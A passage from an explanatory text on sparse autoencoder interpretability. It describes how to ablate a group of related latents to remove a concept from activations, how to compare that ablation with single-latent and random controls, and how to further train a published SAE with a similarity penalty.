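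To remove the concept, the user subtracts the whole sum from the activation. In the example with A at 3 and B at 2, this removes the 39% that remained after switching off A alone. Some of the concept may still be in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Removing everything along the group's directions would remove that remainder too, but it would also delete the parts of other concepts that overlap with those directions, so subtracting the sum is the better first step.

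The user can compare three interventions on the same text: switching off the original latent, switching off the whole group, and switching off a random set of latents with a similar total contribution. If the group has a much larger effect than the single latent and the random set does not, the other members carry information that remains when only the original latent is switched off. If switching off one member changes predictions about algebra and switching off another changes predictions about geometry, they are better kept as separate latents within a family. If no member has a distinct effect, the user can merge them for that purpose and count them once.

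A user with enough compute could also train a published SAE further with a similarity penalty, as Miller and colleagues did. They used one pass through a dataset of mathematical problems, which takes much less compute than training from scratch. The user should then repeat the search for sub-concepts in the new dictionary, because a latent may have changed meaning even if its index is the same.
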